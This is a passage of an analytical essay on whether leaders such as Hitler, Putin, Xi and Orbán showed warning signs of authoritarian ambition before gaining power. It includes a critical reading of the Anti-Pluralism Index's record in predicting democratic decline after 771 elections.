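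In January 1933 Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor, persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor. Papen became vice-chancellor, and only two other Nazis joined the cabinet. He told a worried acquaintance, "We've hired him", according to the memoirs of Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, the finance minister. Another conservative, Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, recorded Papen's boast that within two months they would have pushed Hitler so far into a corner that he would squeal. Both accounts were published only after the war, but they are consistent with the makeup of the cabinet. Papen was relying on Hindenburg's trust and a majority of ministers. Within two months parliament had given Hitler the power to make laws without its consent.

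A failed coup is a less reliable warning than these two careers and Chávez's suggest, because people remember the three men together for having entrenched themselves. Ollanta Humala in Peru and Lucio Gutiérrez in Ecuador also took part in military revolts before they won the presidency, and neither entrenched himself. Papen's mistake is still instructive, because he knew what Hitler wanted but misjudged which of them would control the other. In June 1934 the SS killed two of Papen's closest aides and confined him to his home.

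## Putin and Xi: loyal subordinates chosen by insiders

Unlike Papen, the people who chose Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping had no failed coup or manifesto to go by. Some of them had worked with the candidate for years but had mostly seen him taking orders, which limited the advantage they should have had over voters in judging him.

### What Yeltsin's circle wanted in 1999

By the summer of 1999 Yeltsin was ill, deeply unpopular and near the end of his second term. Swiss prosecutors were investigating senior Russian officials for money laundering, and in August an Italian newspaper reported that the investigation had extended to the Yeltsin family's credit cards. Two popular politicians, the former prime minister Yevgeny Primakov and the Moscow mayor Yuri Luzhkov, were joining forces against him.

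Knight (2024) writes in *The Kremlin's Noose* that Yeltsin's team wanted a prime minister who would be beholden and unwaveringly loyal to them. Boris Nemtsov, a liberal who had once been a possible successor, said that Yeltsin's circle did not care how the new president would lead the country, only what would happen to them. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2000) analysis published in the month of Putin's election, the circle expected him to keep them out of jail and to preserve a system in which businessmen grew rich by stealing from the state.

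They had first sent the businessman Boris Berezovsky to offer Luzhkov Yeltsin's backing in return for legal immunity and a promise to leave the privatizations of the 1990s alone. Luzhkov refused, apparently because he expected them to lose. Even if he had agreed, they could not have held him to it. Kartsev (2020), in *Before Putin*, quotes Yeltsin's remark in his memoir that only someone naive would think decrees or laws could guarantee anything for a former Russian leader. Yeltsin therefore needed a successor who would protect him by choice.

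Sergei Stepashin, who became prime minister in May, seemed a good candidate to succeed Yeltsin. His approval rating rose from 19% to 42% by early August. But he tried to mediate between the Kremlin and its opponents, and he disliked the smear campaigns both sides were running on television. On 9 August Yeltsin replaced him with Putin, then head of the security service, the FSB, and told the country he wanted Putin to be the next president. In polls that month, about 1% of Russians said they would vote for Putin.

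Putin had shown his loyalty most clearly to Anatoly Sobchak, the mayor of St. Petersburg, whom he had served as a deputy. Sobchak lost re-election in 1996. The next year, when Sobchak was facing a corruption investigation, Putin got him out of Russia on a friend's plane. In Frontline's *Gleb Pavlovsky* (2017), the political consultant who worked on Putin's first campaign says this was illegal and Putin could have lost his job or gone to prison for it. Pavlovsky thinks it convinced Yeltsin that Putin could be trusted in extreme situations. However, he never discussed the choice of Putin with Yeltsin, and he gave this explanation 18 years later, after he had become a critic of Putin.

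Putin had also been useful to Yeltsin himself. He was in the room when Yeltsin confronted the prosecutor general, Yuri Skuratov, with a compromising videotape and Skuratov wrote his resignation. In July 1999 Putin's FSB opened an investigation into companies owned by Luzhkov's wife, but backed off after Luzhkov protested on television.

His apparent lack of ambition counted in his favor. Shortly before the election of March 2000, Berezovsky praised him as a man who "had never struggled for power". By Berezovsky's account, Putin said he wasn't sure he was ready to be prime minister and asked to run the gas company Gazprom instead. But Knight also reports that on 8 August Anatoly Chubais, a former Kremlin chief of staff who wanted to keep Stepashin, sent the banker Petr Aven to talk Putin out of the job. Putin arrived late and leapt out of his car shouting, "I have already agreed!"

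In *The Politician*, a chapter of the interview book *First Person* (2000), Putin says he had never seriously thought he might succeed Yeltsin until Yeltsin raised the subject of resigning, two or three weeks before the New Year. This part of his account of his reluctance is hard to believe, because Yeltsin had named him as his successor on national television four months earlier.

### What the choosers said afterwards

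The participants disagree about who chose Putin. Valentin Yumashev, Yeltsin's former chief of staff and later his son-in-law, says Yeltsin did. The banker Sergei Pugachev told a television interviewer that he, Yumashev and Yeltsin's daughter made the choice (Dolgov, 2015, *Fugitive Russian Banker Claims He Orchestrated Putin's Accession to Presidency*). Yumashev has also given two accounts of when Yeltsin decided. In one, Yeltsin had settled on Putin before he appointed Stepashin, and in the other, Stepashin was a serious candidate who disappointed him.

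Yumashev and Yeltsin also give different reasons for choosing Putin. In BBC's *The man who helped make ex-KGB officer Vladimir Putin a president*, Yumashev recalls Putin as a brilliant deputy who had shown himself to be "a liberal and a democrat", and says he has no regrets. Yeltsin said in 2000 that Putin's "soldierly character" had decided the matter, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin Gives Interviews as His New Book Hits the Stands*.

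A record from the time supports both descriptions. In The White House's *Meeting with Russian President Yeltsin* (1999), a declassified note of a conversation in Istanbul that November, Yeltsin tells President Clinton that Putin is a democrat who knows the West, is tough, and will "continue the Yeltsin line on democracy and economics". Yeltsin was speaking without hindsight, but he was recommending his candidate to a foreign president whose goodwill he wanted, so he was unlikely to say that he had chosen Putin for protection.

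Yumashev's later statements deserve some caution too. He helped write the memoir that is the main source for Yeltsin's side of the story. In 2018 the Kremlin revealed that he had been an unpaid adviser to Putin for 18 years, according to The Moscow Times' *‘He Tried to Fire Putin Twice’* (2019). In the interview excerpted there, he says everyone saw something of their own in Putin. In his account, liberals saw a man who would continue Yeltsin's reforms, while soldiers and security officers saw one of themselves.

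### Why a loyalty test also passes the patient

A patron choosing a successor can watch his subordinates' behavior while he can still promote or dismiss them. A loyal subordinate obeys because he feels bound to his patron, while a patient one who wants power for himself obeys because disobedience would end his chances. Both obey, so this is another case of pooling, and years of obedience do not help the patron tell them apart.

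The test screens out some people, but they may be the wrong ones. Suppose a patron has ten candidates. Four would sometimes refuse him but would leave office on time, four are loyal, and two obey him while they wait for a chance to rule indefinitely. If he rejects everyone who has ever refused him, six candidates remain, and the share who are dangerous rises from 20% (two in ten) to 33% (two in six).

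Something like this may have happened in Russia. Primakov had his own following, and the alliance he joined wanted to curb the president's powers. Stepashin insisted in his farewell speech to the cabinet that the government obey the constitution and hold the coming elections on schedule. Neither man had proved that he would give up power, and Yeltsin's circle had good reason to fear Primakov's ties to the Communists. But the circle turned down two candidates who had at least spoken up for limits on power and chose Putin, who had said little.

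Once a subordinate who was biding his time becomes president, he no longer depends on his patron and loses his reason to obey, though he may still wait a while. In a lecture the day after Putin's election, summarized in the Wilson Center's *Predictions for the Putin Presidency* (2000), the political scientist Steven Solnick pointed out that Soviet leaders were weakest at the start, because their predecessors had appointed the officials around them and they needed years to put in their own supporters. A leader chosen by insiders may therefore look restrained at first, whatever he wants.

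The Sobchak flight is decent evidence that Putin stood by his patrons. It is better evidence than ordinary obedience, because Sobchak had already lost his office and could do little for Putin in return. Putin also stood by Yeltsin, who was never prosecuted before his death in 2007. Putin's first decree as acting president gave Yeltsin immunity, though Kartsev notes that it gave Yeltsin's family only social benefits.

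So the test was a good guide to how Putin would treat the man who set it, but a poor guide to how he would treat everyone else. The flight might have suggested as much, since he had shown his loyalty by helping a friend get away from prosecutors, and someone who will break the law for his patron may also break it for his own benefit.

### Putin's public record in 1999 and 2000

Outsiders had very little to judge Putin by. In January 2000, *Reading between the lines to understand Putin* (Shenfield, 2000) compared the situation to Soviet times, when a new leader would appear and nobody knew more than a few bare facts about him. Shenfield turned to Putin's essay *Russia at the Turn of the Millennium* (Putin, 1999), which had come out just before Yeltsin resigned.

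Much of the essay is reassuring. It describes all dictatorships as transient, rejects any official state ideology, and identifies the executive as the main threat to rights and democracy. It calls for courts with more authority and a civil society that can monitor the government. But it also says that Russia will not soon become a second Britain or America, if it ever does, and that Russians see a strong state as the guarantor of order.

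A think tank founded that December apparently wrote the essay, according to the German analyst Götz (2000), who assumed that it reflected some of Putin's basic views. *First Person* is more revealing. Journalists interviewed Putin for it before he won the election (*Being frank about Putin*, The Irish Times), and they pressed him when he was vague.

| Subject | Reassuring | A warning | What happened later |
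|---|---|---|---|
| The constitution | Amending it is not urgent (essay) | Amendments on the president's powers are possible (interviews) | Amendments in 2008 lengthened the presidential term, and others in 2020 reset the count of his terms |
| Time in office | He does not want to keep his post for life (interviews) | Four years may be enough, but it is "a short term" (interviews) | He was still president in 2026 |
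| Regional governors | Voters should go on electing them (interviews) | Moscow should consider being able to remove them (interviews) | He ended their direct election after the Beslan school siege of 2004 |
| The press | Russians have come to value freedom of expression (essay) | A war reporter's work was "more dangerous than firing a machine gun" (interviews) | Gazprom took over NTV, a critical national channel, in 2001 |

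The war reporter was Andrei Babitsky, whom Russian forces in Chechnya had handed over to rebels in exchange for captured soldiers. The interviewers asked what law allowed the state to hand over one of its own citizens. Putin replied that Babitsky had asked for it and should obey his country's laws if he wanted their protection. This was probably the clearest warning in either text, because it concerned something the government had just done to a critic.

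The interviewers also asked Putin whether Russia should restore the monarchy, since he had said that centralized rule was in the country's genetic code. He thought it unlikely, but said that a monarch does not have to worry about elections and can think about the destiny of the people. When they said a restoration was impossible in Russia, he answered that many things seem impossible "and then--bang!" In the same conversation he said that any people will tire of a leader after 16 years, even one as strong as Germany's Helmut Kohl.

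Hindsight can make either remark look telling. Putin made both in answer to journalists' questions, and someone hiding a plan to rule for life would have been unwise to talk about the advantages of monarchy during an election campaign. The remarks show that he was comfortable with concentrated power and said so, but not how long he meant to hold it.

*Putin Predictions of Yore* (Schaffner, 2019) collects conflicting readings of this record by observers at the time. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison saw a pragmatist whose ambitions for Russia were "essentially modern and moderate". The historian Richard Pipes feared a government that would respect popular economic and civil freedoms but repress political expression and exploit anti-Western feeling. Anatol Lieven, a journalist and scholar, expected Putin to try to make Russia more authoritarian but thought he had limited power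 to change the country. Lieven was right about Putin's aims but underestimated his power to carry them out, which is a form of discounting.

### When Putin decided to stay

Yumashev is certain that Putin did not plan a long reign. In Interfax's *Putin didn't plan to be president for 19 years* (2019), he says that Putin expected one term in 1999 and would have been glad to rest after two. He also thought that Putin would probably leave in 2024. Four months later the Russian parliament approved an amendment that allowed Putin to run again, and in 2024 he did. Yumashev had known Putin for more than twenty years when he said this, so either Putin hid his intentions well or he had not yet decided.

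Pavlovsky also believes Putin changed in office. He describes two or three good years in which Putin worked hard and got laws through a parliament he did not control. By the end of the first term, old friends from the KGB and St. Petersburg were offering to do the work for him and gaining influence. Pavlovsky calls 2004 the year of transition. After militants seized a school in Beslan and hundreds of hostages died, Putin became "significantly more authoritarian". He also believed the Orange Revolution in Ukraine that winter was an American operation.

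These shocks cannot explain everything, because Gazprom had taken over NTV three years earlier, and police had arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Russia's richest man and a funder of opposition parties, in October 2003. Pavlovsky traces Putin's distrust of the media to the 1999 campaign, when Putin watched the Kremlin team decide what newspapers and television channels would report. Putin concluded that all journalism worked this way and that criticism was an attack someone had ordered. Pavlovsky and Yumashev also have a reason to prefer the view that Putin changed, because it makes their part in his rise look more innocent.

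The evidence of concealment is better for 2007 and 2008 than for 1999. The constitution barred a third consecutive term, and in 2006 Putin announced that he would leave office but keep his political influence. Carnegie Endowment (2006) commented that this would leave the written constitution intact but change how the country was actually governed. In the autumn of 2007 he agreed to head his party's list for parliament. *Tsarist Notions of Power*, a column in The Moscow Times, predicted that Russia would get a president hand-picked to do his bidding.

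That year an interviewer from Time reminded Putin that Ivan the Terrible had once put a stand-in on the throne and taken it back when it suited him, and asked whether anything like that could happen now. Putin said no, because Russia was not a monarchy and everyone had to live by the constitution. In 2008 he became prime minister under President Dmitry Medvedev, a longtime aide. When the two men announced in September 2011 that Putin would return to the presidency, Putin said they had agreed years earlier on what each would do.

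If that is true, Putin may already have been planning to return when he gave the interview, or he made the plan soon afterwards. He had a motive to claim an early agreement, since it made the swap look less like a demotion for Medvedev. His answer was also technically accurate, because the constitution allowed a former president to return after a break. Even so, his own words suggest that he hid a plan to resume power from the public for several years. Observers could also learn little about his intentions from his leaving the presidency on time in 2008, because a leader who respected the term limit would have done the same.

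Putin had also seen how much a former president depends on his successor. Yeltsin did not trust the law to protect him, so he relied on Putin's goodwill, and Putin would have to rely on someone else's if he left office. This may have mattered more each year as he made enemies. He seems to have preferred centralized power by 2000 and said so fairly openly, but the wish to stay in office indefinitely probably came later. No known private remark from 1999 or 2000 settles the question.

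### A former friend's account of Xi

U.S. Embassy Beijing's *Portrait of Vice President Xi Jinping* (2009), a confidential cable from that November, gives the most detailed publicly available early description of Xi's ambition. It relays the views of a former close friend, by then an American citizen and political science professor. Both men were born in 1953 to senior revolutionaries whom the Communist Party later purged. They knew each other from about 1972, and between 1977 and 1982 they lived across the hall from each other in Beijing and talked almost daily.

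The professor called Xi "exceptionally ambitious" and said he had kept his "eye on the prize" from the beginning. Xi read Marx while their friends made up for the lost years of the Cultural Revolution with romance, drink and Western books. He joined the party in 1974, while it was still holding his father prisoner. The professor felt betrayed by Xi's decision to join, but also understood it as a way to survive by "becoming redder than the red".

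By 1979 Xi was an assistant to Geng Biao, an old comrade of his father's who became defense minister. In 1982 he gave up that post and asked for one in the provinces. He told the professor that if he stayed in the capital, his power base would depend mainly on his father's and Geng's connections and would shrink, and people there would turn against him. He called the provinces his "only path to central power" and said he "would be back one day".

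These private remarks show only that Xi wanted to reach the top. He said nothing about staying there or about ruling without his colleagues' consent. The professor also said that Xi "never showed his hand", which seems to conflict with Xi having told him his career plan. The professor may have meant that Xi hid his political opinions, since he found Xi reserved and difficult to read.

The account also relies on older memories than the cable's date suggests. The professor and Xi had last met in 1987, when Xi was 34, and had since spoken once, by telephone, after Xi's father died. The professor talked to the embassy between 2007 and 2009, just as Xi was joining the party's top committee and becoming vice president. He was recalling the youth of a man widely expected to lead China, and hindsight may have made Xi's path look more deliberate than it was. The cable shows how the professor saw Xi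 before Xi took power, but its report of what Xi said in 1982 is a recollection from about 25 years later.

The professor's forecasts were fairly accurate on domestic policy. He expected Xi to go after corruption aggressively, perhaps at the expense of the newly rich, and Xi began a vast anti-corruption campaign soon after taking over. He was less accurate on foreign policy, where he thought Xi had "no ambition" to confront the United States. He hedged on power, judging that Xi did not care about money but could be "corrupted by power", which leaves open the possibility that Xi became ambitious only in office.

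The professor believed that Xi thought the children of revolutionaries deserved to rule China, and that they mocked people from ordinary commercial families as "shopkeepers' sons". Hu Jintao, the president at the time, came from such a family. If the professor was right, Xi could never truly belong to Hu's camp, and he rose under a leader he looked down on without showing any opposition. However, the professor had not met Xi for two decades, so he was inferring Xi's view of Hu from their shared upbringing. None of the senior officials who chose Xi has described the decision as openly as Yumashev has described Yeltsin's, so it is unclear how far they mistook Xi's deference for loyalty.

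### The reformer many people expected

Reuters reported on the cables in February 2011, 21 months before Xi became general secretary. The Diplomat's *WikiLeaks on Xi Jinping* repeated the cables' description of Xi as an elitist of only average intelligence whom women had found boring, but left out his ambition.

Many foreign observers then expected Xi to be a reformer. In January 2013 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof predicted that Xi would revive economic reform and probably ease political controls, and that the jailed Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo would go free. Liu died in custody in 2017. The optimists had some evidence, since Xi had spent much of his career in coastal provinces that depended on private business and foreign investment, and his father had helped open Guangdong to the world economy after 1978.

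Xi's father was a poor guide to Xi's own politics. The historian Joseph Torigian's biography of the father, *The Party's Interests Come First* (2025), describes a man whose reputation as a liberal captures only part of his life, and who remained devoted to the party that had persecuted him. It also suggests another reason for Xi's decision to join the party in 1974. The professor attributed the decision to calculation, but a son raised by such a father might have joined out of conviction. The party would have had trouble telling the difference, since believers and careerists would both have applied.

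In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the presidency's limit of two consecutive terms. Xi's more powerful post, general secretary, had never had a formal term limit, only a custom of stepping down after ten years. Torigian's earlier book, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), helps explain why that custom was so easy to break. It argues that personal prestige, damaging information about rivals, and control of the army and security services decided the power struggles after Stalin and Mao much more than votes or party rules did. The officials who chose Xi may have been counting on restraints that had never been very strong.

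If his old friend remembered correctly, Xi wanted to reach the top long before he did. It is much less certain when he decided to stay there. He may have intended to in 2012 and waited until he had removed his rivals, or he may have decided after meeting little resistance. He had probably decided by the party congress of October 2017, since he had promoted no obvious successor by then. As with Putin, there is no known private statement from before he took power that he wanted to rule indefinitely.

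## How often warning signs came before power was won

Four careers are too few to show how often leaders who damage democracy show warning signs first. Researchers need many more cases and a definition of a warning sign that someone could have applied before the leaders took office. Political scientists have had such a definition since 1978, but nobody tested it globally until the 2020s.

### Linz's litmus test

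The political scientist Juan Linz proposed a "litmus test" for identifying politicians who are disloyal to democracy. The test is whether they publicly commit to gaining power by legal means, accept rival democratic parties as legitimate, reject the use of force and respect their rivals' civil liberties.

Linz also saw that the test might fail because, in his view, radical parties are frank while they are small but start to "convey equivocal messages" once they appeal to a broader public (quoted in Lührmann, Medzihorsky and Lindberg 2021, *Walking the Talk*). If so, the warning signs fade just as the party gets close to power.

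Linz never fully developed his test. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018), in *How Democracies Die*, turned it into four warning signs, each with a list of questions:

- The politician rejects democratic rules, for example by suggesting that elections be canceled or refusing to accept a credible result.
- He denies that his opponents are legitimate, for example by baselessly calling them criminals or foreign agents.
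- He tolerates or encourages violence, for example by keeping ties to armed gangs.
- He is ready to curtail the civil liberties of opponents and the media, for example by praising repression in other countries.

Levitsky and Ziblatt consider even one of these signs a cause for concern. Many people meet that standard. For example, one sign is endorsing mass protests aimed at forcing a change of government, which opposition leaders in democracies do fairly often. Levitsky and Ziblatt concede that there is "no foolproof advance warning system".

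Levitsky and Ziblatt say that populist outsiders often fail the test. They class five of the 15 presidents elected in Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela from 1990 to 2012 as populist outsiders: Venezuela's Hugo Chávez, Peru's Alberto Fujimori, Bolivia's Evo Morales, and Ecuador's Lucio Gutiérrez and Rafael Correa. All five weakened democratic institutions in office.

All five populist outsiders weakened institutions, but Levitsky and Ziblatt do not say what the other ten presidents did. If five of those ten also weakened institutions, being a populist outsider would have identified only half of the dangerous presidents. Weakening institutions is also a loose test, since Gutiérrez met it without ever entrenching himself. Baturo, Kenny and Balta applied a stricter test, whether populists become dictators, and found that they seldom do.

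### How the Anti-Pluralism Index scores a party

*Walking the Talk* (Medzihorsky and Lindberg 2024), the published version of the 2021 paper, was the first global test of Linz's idea. It could not rely on what parties write about themselves. In a count of favorable mentions of democracy in German party manifestos for 2017, the far-right AfD scored 4.08 and Angela Merkel's center-right CDU scored 0.74. Speeches are more informative, but recordings are scarce for poorer countries and earlier decades.

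Medzihorsky and Lindberg turned instead to expert opinion. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, had asked 665 experts to judge nearly 2,000 parties in 169 countries. Each party had won more than 5% of the vote in a legislative election between 1970 and 2019. At least four experts typically answered each question on a five-point scale, and a statistical model corrected for some experts being harsher than others. Medzihorsky and Lindberg combined four of the questions into an Anti-Pluralism Index, which runs from 0 (pluralist) to 1 (anti-pluralist).

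| Warning sign | What experts judged about the party's leaders | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weak commitment to the democratic process | How clearly they were committed to free elections and to freedom of speech, media, assembly and association | 2 |
| Encouragement of violence | How far they discouraged violence against domestic opponents | 1 |
| Disrespect for minority rights | How often they thought the majority should get its way even if this violated minorities' rights | 1 |
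| Demonization of opponents | How often they used severe personal attacks or demonized their opponents | 0.5 |

Leaders earned the top rating on the first question only if they unambiguously supported these freedoms and pledged to accept defeat in a fair election. The third question only partly matches Linz's test, because he was concerned with the liberties of political rivals rather than those of minorities.

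The formula for the index is

API = 1 − Φ((2P + V + M + 0.5D) / 4.5)

P, V, M and D are the party's scores on the four questions, in the order of the table. Higher scores are more democratic, and 0 is roughly average. Φ uses the bell curve to turn the weighted average into a number between 0 and 1. A party that is average on everything gets 0.5, and one that is one point above average on everything gets 0.16.

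The weights make a big difference. If the second party starts demonizing its opponents, so that D falls from 1 to −1, its index rises only to 0.22. If P falls from 1 to −1 instead, the index rises to 0.46. Experts rated the British Conservatives badly on demonization and minority rights in 2019, but the party scored only 0.35 because it did well on the other two questions.

Medzihorsky and Lindberg call a party anti-pluralist if it scores above 0.43. The number's only significance is that about a quarter of the election winners they studied score above it. The typical score for governing parties in democracies rose from 0.08 in 1970 to 0.28 in 2019, so a fixed cut-off is likely to flag more winners now than it once did.

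### What followed 771 elections

Medzihorsky and Lindberg then looked at which party headed the government after each of 771 elections in democracies between 1970 and 2018, and whether the country was undergoing autocratization a year later. They define autocratization as a decline of more than 10% in V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, either within one year or over a connected period.

| Winner of the election | No autocratization | Autocratization | Total |
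|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralist party | 542 | 36 | 578 |
| Anti-pluralist party | 137 | 56 | 193 |
| All | 679 | 92 | 771 |

Autocratization followed 29% of victories by anti-pluralists and 6% of victories by pluralists. Medzihorsky and Lindberg conclude that most autocratizers give a warning.

The same table shows how often the warning failed, which they do not stress. Anti-pluralists had won 56 of the 92 elections that were followed by autocratization, so the index had a sensitivity of 61% and missed the other 39% of cases. It also wrongly flagged 137 of the 679 elections that were not followed by autocratization, a false-positive rate of 20%.

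About seven in ten warnings were false alarms, meaning that the winner did no measurable damage to democracy within a year. False alarms were this common because harmless elections far outnumbered harmful ones. Autocratization followed 12% of all 771 elections, compared with 29% of those whose winner had a high score and 6% of those whose winner had a low score.

A higher cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. The median score was 0.77 for anti-pluralists whose victories preceded autocratization and 0.68 for the others. A cut-off of 0.77 would therefore have flagged only about 28 of the 92 real cases (30%) and fewer than 69 of the 679 harmless elections (10%).

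Medzihorsky and Lindberg also report the area under the curve (AUC), a measure that does not depend on any cut-off. It is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen election that was followed by autocratization than to a randomly chosen one that was not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Anti-Pluralism Index scored 0.79. To keep the test fair, they re-estimated the model without each pair of elections before using it to rank that pair.

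Other descriptions of a party scored lower, with populism at 0.66, the party's position on economic policy at 0.62 and its cultural conservatism at 0.61. Weak commitment to the democratic process and acceptance of violence each scored 0.77 alone, so someone who checked only one of those two would lose little.

However, information about the country helps predict autocratization about as much as information about the party. When Medzihorsky and Lindberg added facts such as national income and the strength of the courts, the AUC of the anti-pluralism model rose to 0.83, while the models based on populism and economic policy reached 0.82 and 0.83. High anti-pluralism scores were still clearly linked to autocratization, but including anti-pluralism hardly improved the ranking of elections by risk.

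In the 56 cases that the index identified, the leaders' ambition seems to have been discounted more than concealed, since experts could see and record their contempt for democratic rules and they won anyway. In the 36 missed cases, the leaders may have concealed their ambition, acquired it in office, or presided over a decline they did not cause. By this count, leaders successfully hid their hostility to democracy in at most 39% of the cases. But none of the index's four questions covers how long a leader wants to rule, so even an openly anti-pluralist leader may have hidden a plan never to leave office.

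### How the index scored Chávez, Erdoğan and others

| Party | Early score | Later score | What happened to democracy, by V-Dem's measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chávez's party, Venezuela | 0.95 (1998) | Stayed high | Fell from 0.72 in 1999 to 0.33 in 2015 |
| AKP, Turkey | Below 0.43 (2002) | 1.0 (2018) | No longer a democracy from 2014 |
| Fidesz, Hungary | Below 0.43 (early 2000s) | 0.88 (2018) | Fell from 0.81 in 2010 to 0.49 in 2018 |
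| Law and Justice, Poland | 0.23 (2005) | 0.71 (2015), 0.80 (2019) | Fell from 0.89 in 2014 to 0.69 in 2019 |

Chávez is the easy case, since he had led a coup. Xi is outside the study altogether, because it covers only elections in democracies.

The AKP's score on the index rose at every election after the party was founded. By the time its score was high enough to flag the party, the AKP had been governing for years, so the warning came too late to help anyone decide whether to let it into office.

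By the experts' ratings, Law and Justice (PiS) was not openly anti-pluralist when it first won power in 2005, but it clearly was before the 2015 election, which returned it to power after eight years in opposition. Yet Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg developed their model of the closet autocrat with this party in mind. The experts may have noticed more than ordinary voters did, or they may have found the anti-pluralism easier to see because they already knew what PiS went on to do to the courts.

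Other parties never gave the sign, since a leader can capture the state through appointments without attacking democracy in his speeches. GERB, a Bulgarian party, scored 0.13 when it won power in 2009. It then put loyalists in charge of media outlets, the council that oversees the judiciary and the anti-corruption agencies. Bulgaria's democracy score fell from 0.72 to 0.59 over the next ten years.

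### Orbán and the limits of a good record

Viktor Orbán had an even stronger democratic record than Erdoğan when he returned to power in 2010. His party, Fidesz, began in the late 1980s as a movement of liberal democrats. He governed democratically as prime minister from 1998 to 2002 and left office after losing an election. Levitsky and Ziblatt call his authoritarian turn after 2010 "a genuine surprise".

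After 2010, Orbán weakened the Constitutional Court, the election commission and the independent media, using a majority large enough to change the constitution. He had earlier accepted an election defeat, which is perhaps the best evidence that a politician will accept another.

There had been some warning signs, though mostly outside Orbán's public rhetoric. According to *Democracy under Threat* (2023), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, he spent his years in opposition taking over his own party. He changed its constitution so that he controlled the choice of local leaders, every parliamentary candidate and the head of the parliamentary group. In September 2009 he told a closed meeting of supporters in the village of Kötcse that one large governing party could dominate Hungarian politics for the next 15 to 20 years. A magazine published the speech before the election.

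The speech is the kind of evidence from the time that is missing for Putin and Xi, though a politician can hope to keep winning elections without meaning to rig them. Lührmann and colleagues also mention Fidesz's rhetoric around 2010 as an exception to the rule that such parties get vaguer as they approach power. So Orbán's turn may have been less surprising to people who followed him closely in 2009 than to those who relied on his record from 1998.

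CNAS attributes the change to Orbán's conclusion that he needed absolute control over his party. If that is right, his ambition probably grew after a defeat, while he was out of office, rather than being hidden since his youth or produced by eight years of continuous power. In that case, a screening in 1998 could not have detected the ambition because he did not yet have it.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election after 16 consecutive years as prime minister. Autocratizing leaders seldom lose elections once their country is no longer a democracy, and V-Dem had stopped classifying Hungary as one in 2018. *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* counts 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which an autocratizing incumbent or his party sought re-election. They lost 22 of the 54 held in democracies (41%), but only 8 of the 51 held in autocracies (16%). Orbán's defeat shows that a country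 can go through severe autocratization without its leader becoming impossible to remove. It does not show that earlier alarm about him was mistaken, since he had spent years weakening the rules that could have removed him.

### Problems with the count

Even if every rating were perfect, the true figure could be about 10 percentage points above or below 61%, because there are only 92 cases. There are also several reasons to doubt that the 61% measures how often individual leaders gave a warning before they first won power.

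The experts rated each party's leadership before a particular election. In 2002 they were rating the AKP, a new party with a moderate program and several prominent founders. Erdoğan was in another party when he made his remarks as mayor of Istanbul, including the one about democracy being a means. An index of individuals might have flagged him. A party's score can also change quickly with its leader, and Medzihorsky and Lindberg attribute the US Republicans' high score in 2016 (0.69) to Donald Trump's campaign.

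Klašnja, Hollyer and Titiunik (2023) study individual leaders in *Charismatic Leaders and Democratic Backsliding*, using data on democracies from 1950 to 2020. They find that charismatic leaders are associated with democratic breakdown and with parties becoming less liberal. They argue that this happens because a party that depends on its leader's appeal loses its power over him. But charisma isn't evidence of what a leader wants, even though it affects what he can get away with.

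V-Dem collected the ratings long after many of the elections, so hindsight bias could have made the early signs look stronger than they were. An expert who rated Chávez's party for 1998, for example, knew what Chávez had done since. If hindsight bias pushed 10 of the 56 cases over the cut-off, the real sensitivity was 50%.

Lührmann and colleagues reply that the experts did not judge parties in 2000 by what those parties did later. The low early scores for the AKP and PiS support this reply, since experts who relied on later events would have given both parties high scores from the start. A smaller bias could still exist. Researchers could settle the question by recording the scores before each election and then comparing them with what the winners did.

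The most serious problem is probably that the 771 elections include re-elections, so some of the "warnings" came from governments that were already attacking democracy. Suppose a party has a low score when it first wins, starts dismantling checks on its power two years later, and is then re-elected twice with a high score while the country is still a democracy. The table would record one harmless victory for a pluralist party and two correct warnings. The sensitivity for this party would be 100%, even though its score gave no warning before it first took office.

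The AKP's 2002 election win probably doesn't count as a miss, because Somer shows Turkey's democracy scores starting to fall only in 2004. Medzihorsky and Lindberg re-estimated their models for new incumbents only, as a check on their results, but their article gives no counts of hits and misses for that group. The 61% therefore can't be read as the share of newcomers who gave a warning, which could well be lower.

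A patient leader would easily pass a test that looks only one year past an election. Medzihorsky and Lindberg repeated the analysis for the second and third years after each election and reached the same conclusions. Three years is still short for someone like Putin, who took more than 20 years to reset the count of his terms.

The outcome is any fall in the country's democracy score, including declines the winner did not cause. The 36 missed cases include Brazil under Dilma Rousseff, whose opponents removed her from office in 2016. Medzihorsky and Lindberg also mention small declines under pluralists, in Hungary in 2007 and the United States in 2015, that came before larger ones under other leaders. If the winner did not cause the decline in 10 of the 36 cases, the index would have caught 56 of 82 real cases, or 68%. Counting such cases as misses understates the index's accuracy, though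 hindsight and re-elections probably have the opposite effect.

V-Dem's experts supplied both the ratings of parties and much of the data on democracy, so a government's bad reputation could affect both. Lührmann and colleagues also tried Polity, a separate measure of democracy that runs from −10 to 10. After controlling for conditions in the country, the most anti-pluralist parties were associated with a fall of only about half a point relative to the least, with a standard error of a quarter of a point. They argue that Polity is too imprecise to pick up gradual damage by incumbents. That is plausible, but the strong result then depends on V-Dem's own measure.

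Some of the leaders counted as false alarms may still have wanted to undermine democracy. The political scientist Stokes argues that some would-be autocrats never try because they expect to lose office if they do. The earlier paper offers some support for this. On V-Dem's scale for the strength of courts, parliaments and the rule of law, the median was 0.73 where anti-pluralists governed without autocratization, as in Silvio Berlusconi's Italy, and 0.66 where autocratization followed. The 20% false-positive rate is therefore a fair measure of how often the index wrongly predicted harm, but it may overstate how often the index was wrong about a leader's aims.

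### Parties built around one leader

Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright look for warning signs in how a party is organized, which is harder to disguise than what its leader says. They study personalist parties, which exist mainly to advance the leader's career and which the leader often founded. In research on ruling parties in democracies from 1991 to 2020, summarized in the CNAS report, they find that personalist parties raise the risk of both sudden democratic breakdown and gradual democratic decline.

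In an ordinary party, senior figures have their own careers and supporters, and they expect the party to outlast its leader, so they have a reason, and some power, to stop him if he damages it. In a personalist party, they owe their positions to him and would probably lose them if he fell. They have neither the motive nor the power to resist when he tries to weaken a court or remove a term limit.

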